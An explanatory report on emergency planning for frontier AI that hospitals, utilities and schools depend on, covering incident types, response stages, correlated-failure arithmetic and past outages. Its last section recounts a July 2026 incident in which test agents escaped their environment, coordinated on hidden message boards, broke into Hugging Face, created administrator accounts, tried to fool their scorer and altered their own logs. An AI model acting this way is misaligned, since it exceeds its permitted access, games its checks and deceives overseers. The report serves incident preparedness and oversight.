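# Emergency response plans for frontier AI systems that infrastructure, health care and schools depend on

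## What an emergency plan for an AI developer is

An emergency response plan is a written and rehearsed set of triggers, roles, actions and contacts for an emergency. Nuclear power stations and airports have had such plans for decades, but the idea that frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) should have them is only a few years old. These plans matter because hospitals, utilities and schools now build the models into their daily work, so a fault in one model can affect many of them at once. In its plan, the developer decides in advance how its staff will recognise a dangerous failure, stop it, warn the people affected, help keep essential services running and return to normal.

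Suppose that a hundred hospitals use one company's model, through a software supplier, to draft medication orders. At about two in the morning, a pharmacist notices that the draft dose of a blood thinner is ten times too high. Half an hour later, a second hospital reports the same error. The developer's on-call engineer knows that the company updated the model the previous evening, but not whether the update caused the error. Switching the model off for everyone would stop the bad doses but also remove a tool that some wards have planned their night shifts around. Restoring last week's version would disrupt the wards less, provided that version was sound. Warning the hospitals and leaving the model on would mean relying on tired people to catch every error. Someone has to choose within the hour, probably without knowing the cause. That person will have the necessary authority, telephone numbers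 and a working older version only if the company arranged for them months earlier.

### Incidents, control incidents, near misses and emergencies

An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or escapes the limits that people set for it. Legal definitions are narrower because they determine what a developer must report. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) of NIST, the US standards agency, sorted incidents by the AI system's role. They put attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data, under "AI as the object". They put harm from misuse or malfunction, including operational failures in critical infrastructure, under "AI as the subject". The wrong dose counts as a malfunction, unless somebody tampered with the model.

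Five months later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA defined a more specific class of event, the control incident, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document covers "super intelligence" (SI), the term US government documents have used for advanced AI since autumn 2026, and in particular AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task with limited human supervision. It defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight. A breakout from a test environment qualifies even if the agent touches nothing else and harms nobody outside the company.

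The word "uninstructed" excludes actions caused by an attacker. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, because the attacker instructed it. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The press release that accompanied the guidance (NSA, 2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This description leaves out the exception for attackers and seems to require an effect on the world. The definition in the guidance is safer to plan around.

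A cybersecurity incident is, roughly, an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaches security policy. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. But an agent might also move machinery or make a payment without authorisation, and without breaching any computer. This changes the response, because a security team usually looks for an intruder, closes the way in and restores the system from a clean copy. When an agent is the source, there may be no intruder to expel, and the clean copy may be the same model that caused the trouble.

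The hospital case could be any of these. It is a malfunction if a bad update caused it, a cybersecurity incident if an attacker altered the model, and a control incident if an agent with permission only to draft orders began changing orders that doctors had already approved. Nobody can tell which at half past two, so a plan that required the engineer to classify the event before acting would be nearly useless. The triggers have to be things people can observe, such as two matching reports of a tenfold overdose.

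A near miss is an event that caused no incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a pharmacist catches a potentially fatal dose before a nurse gives it, the error is a near miss. The agencies define the term only for control incidents. An example might be an open route to the internet that engineers find in a test environment before any agent has used it. Near misses are worth recording because they expose gaps in controls with little or no harm.

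The October guidance does not define "emergency". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses on threats that are "time-sensitive", which is close to ordinary usage: an emergency is an incident severe or fast enough to need action beyond ordinary procedures, often by several organisations at once. A hospital would handle one wrong dose on one ward through its usual routines, but the same error in a hundred hospitals on the same night would be an emergency, even if an identical fault in the model caused both. The threshold between the two is mostly undecided. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human oversight should set off an emergency response.

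### Prepare, detect, respond, recover, report

The planning cycle comes from cybersecurity. NIST issued its guide to handling computer security incidents in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The 2012 edition had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued in a talk that each phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent (summarised in the workshop programme, NIST, 2026). The October 2026 guidance groups its ten practices into five stages, and makes recovery and reporting separate stages.

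The **Prepare** stage produces the plan and the means to carry it out. In *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the plan lists the scenarios that call for action and the triggers for each, names the response team, and sets out who may make which decisions. In one of the paper's examples, about 15 per cent of a model's answers stop matching the questions between one and two in the morning. When customers have marked 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the night team checks the playbook, finds that it allows a full shutdown without further permission, and orders one.

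In that scenario, the essential users whom the company kept connected went on receiving the bad answers, which matters for hospitals. Keeping them connected makes sense when the danger comes from another customer's misuse, but when it comes from the model's own output, the most vulnerable users are left exposed. A plan therefore needs different actions for different kinds of failure. Saul (2026), writing from the cloud provider's side, similarly advised working out in advance what the team can isolate without breaking the systems that customers rely on, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

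**Detect.** Detection produces an alert that someone has checked and ranked. O'Brien and colleagues sort alerts into real incidents, known and approved activity such as a security test, and false alarms. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists verification as a separate step. It matters in the hospital case because two telephone calls might reflect one fault in the model, one mistake in the supplier's software, or a coincidence. The developer cannot see the wards, and its monitoring may not flag a well-formed sentence that contains the wrong number, so the first real evidence is likely to come from outside, through whatever channel the company has given hospitals for reporting it.

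The team **responds** by stopping the incident and keeping the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops an incident from spreading or continuing, from remediation, which fixes the cause. Containment can be as small as blocking one account or as large as shutting down a model. Going back to last week's version might contain the dosage fault in minutes. Explaining the fault could take weeks, and will take longer if nobody saved the faulty version and its logs. Containment can't undo a wrong dose that a nurse has already given. The patient will need a doctor, and the developer's job is then to help the hospitals find out which patients received a wrong dose.

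In the **recovery** stage, the team decides whether to restart the system and justifies that decision. This can be close to routine in ordinary computing, but with an AI model the team has to show that the behavior that caused the emergency has stopped. The agencies therefore ask developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about far worse events, where lifting containment before removing the threat would bring back the original danger. Companies also face commercial pressure to restart. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a contract guaranteeing minimum uptime could push a company to restore a dangerous model, and they suggest writing exceptions for emergencies into such contracts. They also call for a later review of why the earlier risk assessment missed the problem.

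**Report.** The developer reports to the affected parties, the government and the public. In slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes a formal report to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Although this stage is listed last, some reporting has to happen first. The hospitals need a warning in the first hour, before anyone understands the fault, and O'Brien and colleagues place the alert to government at the start of the response.

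### Safety frameworks and continuity plans

Most leading developers already publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards apply if it finds them. A framework is mostly about prevention, meaning whether to release a model and with what protections, whereas an emergency plan sets out what to do if prevention fails.

Frameworks usually cover emergencies only briefly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, half marks for its escalation procedures. In the policy it graded, Anthropic wrote, "We will develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios." The scenarios were a pause in training when a model reaches a capability threshold, a security incident involving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and severe jailbreaks or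 vulnerabilities in released models. The evaluation found few specific actions for the security and jailbreak cases, and no mention of sharing information with outsiders during an incident. These findings show what a company has published, not what its staff would do, and it may well have fuller private procedures. But a hospital cannot plan around procedures it has never seen. The listed scenarios also don't clearly cover a model giving a wrong dosage in ordinary use.

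Chinese emergency management has four phases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) places capability thresholds and their safeguards in the first phase, prevention and preparedness, and places suspending access to a dangerous model in a later phase, response and rescue. On this view, a company that has only a safety framework has done only the early part of emergency planning.

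A continuity plan, by contrast, sets out how work goes on while the AI system is unavailable. The deployer, the organisation that uses the developer's model in its own work, writes most of it. In the hospital, the plan might consist of printed dosing tables, a pharmacist who checks every order by hand, and a rule about which operations to postpone. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, recommends this kind of manual or reduced service as part of incident response, along with vendor coordination.

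The two plans depend on each other. A developer can shut down a model with less worry if hospitals can manage without it, and a hospital needs to know how much warning it will get to choose a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted developers and safety-critical customers to agree in their contracts on fallbacks such as an older model, non-AI software or human operators. Practice seems to lag well behind. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a survey by ISACA, a professional association for information technology, in which 71 per cent of organisations had never run an AI incident response exercise. The survey covered organisations in general, so the figure for hospitals may be higher or lower.

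### Who has to act

No single party can handle the hospital case alone. The developer can change or withdraw the model but does not know which patients received a dose. The hospital knows which patients did and can stop using the tool, but it cannot tell whether other hospitals have the same problem. A cloud provider often owns the machines that run the model and sometimes hosts its own copy, so it has some power to monitor the model and shut it down. Regulators can pass on a warning to hospitals that never contacted the developer. Emergency services treat the injured and may also be customers. O'Brien and colleagues name them among the users whom a developer might keep connected when it restricts access.

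Responsibilities for responding to AI incidents remain unsettled. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls current response practices fragmented and sometimes improvised, and recommends exercises that test providers and deployers together. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November after a May workshop, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

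### Where the idea came from

Companies withdrew models before anyone had written much about how to do it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its scientific model Galactica after three days. In a September 2023 paper, O'Brien and colleagues cited both cases and observed that neither model had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. Their paper is about the harder case, in which a model that customers depend on proves dangerous after release. Most applied work on catastrophic risk at the time dealt with tests before release. They argued that such tests would miss some dangers, partly because people keep finding ways to make an existing model more capable. They limited their proposal to models that a developer serves through its own interface, since nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

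In 2024 Wasil and colleagues examined how the US government could handle three scenarios: an AI system that escapes human control, foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who get round a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. They recommended measures including formal plans with agreed triggers, regular drills, and inspectors stationed inside AI companies. The RAND report on loss of control, published by Somani and colleagues in July 2025, defines the term as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

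The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with including AI in incident response standards, although CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged the plan a high-level blueprint that left open questions about who had authority to act. By November, several recent legal frameworks, including a Californian statute, referred to loss of control, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation Apollo Research.

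The vocabulary has changed over time and can mislead. In May 2026, Gruetzemacher reserved "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A control incident in the October 2026 sense may end when an engineer stops one process. The hospital's wrong dose may be neither, and it is not the main concern of the newest official guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote that guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but added that the practices may also apply to deployers. Raunak and Cihon had announced separate work on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety.

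## How an AI failure could spread through infrastructure, hospitals and schools

If a hundred hospitals use the same AI model, an error in it can give them all the same wrong dose recommendation on the same night. A shared model can also cause widespread harm if it becomes unavailable, if agents running on it take actions nobody instructed, or if attackers use it against essential services. The extent of the harm depends on how many organisations use the model and how badly their work suffers when it is unavailable or faulty.

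### How much the three sectors rely on AI

US hospitals quickly adopted generative AI, the kind that writes text. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 per cent used it in 2024 and another 24.7 per cent planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that the actual figure for 2025 was 77 per cent. The most common use, at 73 per cent of hospitals, was listening to a consultation and drafting the clinical note. About a third used AI to write discharge summaries, and 54 per cent used some form of AI to support clinical decisions.

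A hospital with a single tool counts as a user in these figures, so they are a poor guide to how much hospitals depend on AI. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30 per cent of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and only 2 per cent ran it across the whole organisation.

The figures also don't show which model each tool runs on. Richwine and colleagues asked who had developed the tools, and 85 per cent of the hospitals with generative AI had some from third parties, meaning neither the hospital nor its health records supplier. A third party's product may run on another company's model, so two hospitals that chose different suppliers could both depend on one frontier model without knowing it. The survey can't show how often that happens.

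Surveys differ widely on how far utilities have adopted AI. In a mid-2025 survey reported by Enlit, 96 per cent of respondents called AI a strategic priority, but only 4 per cent said their company had a mature, well-funded programme. S&P Global (2026) surveyed utilities together with oil and gas companies, and 35 per cent described generative AI as "fully integrated" across the organisation, while 27 per cent said the same of AI agents. The wording probably explains some of the gap, since a company can give every department a chatbot without having a mature programme. The inclusion of oil and gas companies may also contribute.

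What utilities use AI for matters more. In the S&P Global survey, 74 per cent of utilities had used it to forecast energy demand and 75 per cent to predict when equipment would need maintenance, though specialised models may do much of that work. T&D World's *Deloitte*, an article on the consultancy's April 2026 survey of 60 US utilities, lists inspection, early fault detection and outage management among the most mature uses. Real-time autonomous control of the grid remains limited, according to Verdantix's *Market Insight*. A model failure today would therefore be more likely to give operators bad information than to cut off a city's power directly. That may change, because about a quarter of the AI projects that S&P Global's respondents had funded over the previous year were meant to let AI act without human intervention.

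In education, most figures measure how many pupils and teachers choose to use AI, not whether schools depend on it. The share of US middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48 per cent in May 2025 to 62 per cent in December, according to RAND survey data in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reported that 59 per cent of schoolteachers had used AI tools the year before. A chatbot failure on a normal school day would inconvenience these students and teachers, but their schools would stay open.

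Schools often have little control over this use. About a third of the 2,069 US teachers Gallup surveyed in early 2026 received no guidance from administrators on how to use AI tools. Some AI also reaches schools without anyone there choosing it. *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a dispute in which Google told large school districts that it could not keep its AI-written answers off the top of search results.

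### Four routes to wide harm

When a model becomes unavailable, every organisation that relies on it loses it at once. This has already happened to AI tools in general use. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's assistant Copilot went down along with the company's email service on 11 November 2026. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Schools have also lost access to ordinary software. Canvas, a website teachers use to hand out course materials and collect assignments, failed in October 2025 and again in May 2026.

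The examples for infrastructure and health care are still hypothetical. Electricity companies might lose a shared forecasting model on the afternoon of a heatwave, just as they have to decide how much power to buy. If hospitals across a city lost the AI that drafts their notes, doctors who had relied on it for two years would have to write their own and would see fewer patients, so queues would grow at every hospital on the same day.

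A failure is harder to notice when a model gives many users the same wrong output, because everything appears to work. A second opinion catches many human mistakes because people make different ones, but in the hypothetical blood thinner case, a second pharmacist who checks the dose with the same model will get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation. In another hypothetical case, a model that underestimated demand in a cold spell could lead several neighbouring utilities to buy too little power, each counting on imports from others that were also short.

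In schools, a marking tool might reject a correct way of solving equations and lower the grades of every pupil who had learned it. That example is also hypothetical, but some pupils already accept AI output unchecked. Schwartz cites observers who visited 32 classrooms in seven US states and saw pupils paste Google's AI-written answer into their work, usually without reading it. Those answers may well have been right, but pupils who don't read an answer won't catch a wrong one.

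Agents that take actions nobody asked for can do damage before anyone knows something is wrong. The nearest real case is the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face is a kind of digital infrastructure, but not a public utility. In a hypothetical case at a water company, a manager asks an agent to suggest ways to reduce false alarms at a pumping station, and the agent changes the alarm settings itself, which stops the real alarms too. In two other hypothetical cases, a hospital agent told to shorten a waiting list might cancel follow-up appointments, and a school's agent might clear storage space by deleting coursework that teachers haven't marked yet.

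Any one of these would be a local mishap. But if a thousand organisations run agents on the same model, and those agents take the same shortcut on the same kind of task, the harm could reach many organisations at once. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

Finally, attackers can use a capable model against services that have never bought it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a Google report on criminals who use language models and agents to study security patches, work out which flaw each patch repairs, and exploit it. Hypothetically, attackers might use the same method to adapt one break-in to the control software of dozens of small water companies.

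Attacks on health care and education have succeeded before, though the AI-assisted versions discussed here are hypothetical. When an attack forces a hospital onto its downtime procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. The Canvas failure of May 2026 followed an attack by a criminal group, and the news coverage did not attribute it to AI.

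### The arithmetic of shared dependence

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each face a 1 per cent chance of losing their AI system on any given day. The average number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day, whether the hospitals run separate systems or all share one. Independent failures of separate systems would be spread across many days, whereas a failure of the shared system would affect all 1,000 hospitals at once, on about one day in 100.

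If the systems are separate and fail independently, the daily number stays close to ten, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. More than 20 hospitals would lose their systems on the same day only about once in two years, and the chance of all 1,000 losing them together is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. If the hospitals share one system, all 1,000 lose it together on one day in 100, or three or four times a year, and none lose it on the other days.

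Most real arrangements fall between the two. If ρ is the correlation between failures at any two hospitals, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ). A correlation of just 0.01, far too small for any one hospital to notice, multiplies the variance by about 11 and raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4. So even a little hidden sharing, such as several suppliers building their products on the same model, can greatly increase the variation in how many hospitals fail at once.

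Hospital failures do more harm when they happen together because hospitals rely on one another for help. If ten of 1,000 hospitals fail, ambulances can go to the other 990, but if all of them fail, ambulances have nowhere better to go. Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that fail together, so that twice as many failures do four times the harm. The average daily harm is then about 110 units if the hospitals use separate systems and 10,000 if they share one, roughly 90 times as much, even though the average number of failures is the same.

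A large provider's system may well fail far less often than anything a small hospital could run for itself. On the same assumption about harm, however, the shared system would have to fail no more than about once in 25 years to do as little damage as the separate ones. That assumption is crude, and a milder one would favour the provider more. Separate systems may not be realistic anyway. In *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack*, Mangrum (2026) reported experts' view that local school divisions probably could not build their own learning platforms. Most schools will keep sharing systems, so they will need a fallback for when the shared system fails.

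### What past outages did

The best measurement of a shared failure in health care comes from an outage caused by ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its Falcon program to millions of Windows computers at once. The computers crashed, and technicians had to repair each one by hand, which took some organisations days.

A research team in San Diego was already monitoring hospital networks for signs of ransomware when the CrowdStrike outage began. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) reported the team's findings in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, published in JAMA Network Open. The team probed the hospitals' internet addresses every three hours, and every two and a half hours it tested the interfaces through which outside software requests patient records. It compared the day of the update with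 the two weeks on either side.

The researchers detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data, or 34 per cent. Failures of the records interfaces averaged 6 a day before 19 July, rose to 128 that day, and averaged 10.5 a day afterwards. Independent faults would almost never produce such a jump. Four of the researchers examined 1,098 failed services and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring systems and the portals where staff read patients' records. Most services (58 per cent) recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent were down for more than two days.

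Tully and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, and they could not tell from outside whether a ward had switched to paper and carried on. They studied only organisations that used Epic's records system, so the 34 per cent may not apply to other hospitals.

The Falcon update is still a close parallel to a bad model update, because it reached everyone at once and no early failures could warn other users. An AI failure would probably be easier to repair, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can restore an older version centrally, without sending a technician to each machine. It would be harder to detect, because the San Diego method finds systems that have stopped responding, and a model that drafts prescriptions for ten times the correct dose still responds normally to every probe. Even for outages, Tully and colleagues knew of no organisation that could monitor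 hospital systems across the United States in near real time.

A school can depend on companies it has never dealt with. FOX6's *Canvas website down for several hours Monday for students after AWS outage* (2025) reported that a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, cut many school and college students off from Canvas on 20 October 2025. About 19,000 students and 2,400 instructors at Stanford University use Canvas each quarter. According to The Stanford Daily's *AWS outage sparks campus-wide disruption* (2025), the AWS trouble began at 12:11 a.m., and the company declared all services back to normal at 3:01 p.m.

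The May 2026 failure lasted about a day but came during final exams. Canvas went offline on a Thursday after a data breach, and *Canvas system used by thousands of schools is back online* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reported its return on Friday. Canvas has 30 million users and serves half of the higher education institutions in North America, according to its parent company (Michigan Public, 2026). School districts in a dozen states also reported disruption (CNN, *Canvas hack*, 2026). Evidence of the consequences is mostly anecdotal, such as accounts of professors scrambling to send out course materials some other way. There is no equivalent of the hospital study for schools.

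Unrelated outages that happen close together can also look like one shared failure. After Microsoft's outage on 11 November 2026, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the NSA all had failures the next day. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that officials and the companies said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Independent failures sometimes happen close together by chance, so the cluster alone is weak evidence of a common cause. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused its outage, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

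AI may have contributed indirectly to one outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems had not come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws the month before. If thousands of organisations hurry to install the same patch, they become more likely to fail at the same time, even if they have no supplier in common.

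### Sudden and slow harm

Staff notice an outage within minutes, but a slow harm can continue for months because no single day looks unusual. If a decision-support tool caused one serious error for every 10,000 patients, and 1,000 hospitals each used it for 100 patients a day, it would injure ten people a day across the country. Each hospital would see one case every 100 days on average, and would probably put it down to bad luck. Only someone who collected reports from many hospitals could see the pattern.

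The school equivalent is a tutoring system that teaches negative numbers wrongly for a year. Pupils finish their exercises, the system marks the wrong answers as right, and the teacher sees good scores. An exam the following summer might reveal the mistake. Switching off the tutor would then protect next year's class, but this year's pupils would still need reteaching. In infrastructure, a maintenance model that overlooked one kind of wear could let it build up until equipment of the same age began to fail in many places at about the same time. All three cases are hypothetical.

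The best evidence of an actual slow harm comes from AI that worked rather well. Schwartz describes a working paper by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, who analysed 30 months of data on more than 26,000 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. They compared students who had started using generative AI at different times and estimate that its use shortened homework time and raised homework grades but lowered closed-book exam scores by about 20 per cent, so a school that tracked only homework would have thought its pupils were improving.

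The estimate relies on students' own reports of when they began using AI, and those who started early may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their exams. It may not apply to other countries or to tools designed for teaching. Schwartz, who wants schools to bar general-purpose chatbots, sees some promise in purpose-built tutors that withhold the answer. The finding is still awkward for emergency planners because it fits none of the four routes. The AI was available, its answers were good enough to raise grades, and the harm needed neither a runaway agent nor an attacker. Alarms based on outages or complaints would have missed it. This kind of harm may belong more to education policy than to an emergency plan, but someone has to give students closed-book tests to detect it.

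The evidence is thinnest for education. In the RAND survey, 67 per cent of students said that greater use of AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, as MeriTalk reported, but this is opinion, not a measured loss of skill. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found that better-off parents encourage their teenagers to use AI more than poorer parents do, so national averages could also hide an effect. Schools are buying AI tools quickly, often with little independent evidence about long-term learning and almost no way to check whether the tools work, according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*. Such schools have no baseline for detecting when an AI tutor has begun to mislead pupils.

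## How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded to the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. This was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. The response is unusually well documented because both companies published accounts of what their staff knew and did, and outside researchers read many of the agents' own records.

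OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill, with some of the usual safeguards turned off to measure their maximum capability. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What people knew and did |
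|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed a software server that they shared. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. |
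| 6–7 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online, told the software's maker about the flaw and restarted its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new board. OpenAI's security staff did not notice. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and cut them off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
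| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its own evidence to the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked the test across the company. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admitted its role. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research model and its close relatives, and found one last running version on 29 July. |
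| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports. |

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before the break-in. The first came in late May, but what the team saw then never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day as the technical report it accompanied, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report uses "could have" instead of "should have".

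The June warning is harder to explain, because the monitoring tool raised an alert and the responders correctly traced it to agents that were using a message board and moving through the network. They let the run continue anyway, and OpenAI did not explain why. One plausible explanation is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is going well.

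OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, and its responders fixed what they had found. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, so they dealt only with the compromised server and not with the agents, which had learned to cooperate. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. The server was clean, but some of the agents using it ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was active. The federal guidance issued in October includes a containment check meant to prevent this kind of restart.

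### Hugging Face found the attack first

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI system for sorting security signals connected several of them and flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked stolen credentials and told the police. Before learning who the attacker was, they also advised users to replace their access tokens.

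The agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend coverage also mattered for OpenAI, whose server had crashed on Saturday, July 4, and whose decisive alert came on a Sunday.

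The investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and turned first to commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A hospital or utility that expects to use a commercial model for the same job would benefit from testing it in a drill first.

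Hugging Face could not work out whose model had attacked it. OpenAI had the evidence on its own systems but didn't connect it to the attack until 20 July, a week after the agents' last significant activity at Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection partly by luck, after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own research systems, which had played no part in the events that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Without this second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

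The two companies connected their findings within about a day of the alert. OpenAI's responders preserved the files that agents had stored on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they called Hugging Face, its staff said they had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had seen the address of OpenAI's server in their own investigation. The companies could match their findings because OpenAI had kept the evidence and Hugging Face had kept track of which credentials it had revoked.

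OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but a reader could easily have concluded that the company had also noticed the attack on Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI added that agents had used four accounts on four other services and that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services.

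### Ten days to stop one model

Responders were slow compared with the agents on 19 July, first trying to stop the tests five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and extended their control over the company's research machines. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

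OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. Four days later its staff found another version from the same family still running with little traffic. The company evidently lacked a complete list of where its models were running, and without one it could not be sure it had stopped them all.

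### What the METR investigation found

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Mostly with the help of AI, they read about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

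METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. After one agent found and shared a way to extract data from Hugging Face on 11 July, hundreds of others quickly stopped what they were doing and joined in. Many did so while acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. By that afternoon, a responder who had planned for one misbehaving agent would have faced hundreds.

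METR also found that many of the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's July account, which said the agents were trying to get the answers. A company relying on the July account might have tried to contain the agents by simply moving the answers somewhere safer, which would not have removed the reason for the attack.

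It is also unclear how much anyone's actions contributed to the attack's decline. A large share of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents managed to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI wrote that agents had tried, but that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI supplied, or about 7 per cent. The reports may cover different sets of records. Every alteration METR found was a small and obvious test, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Either way, investigators can't assume that an agent's own log accurately records what it did.

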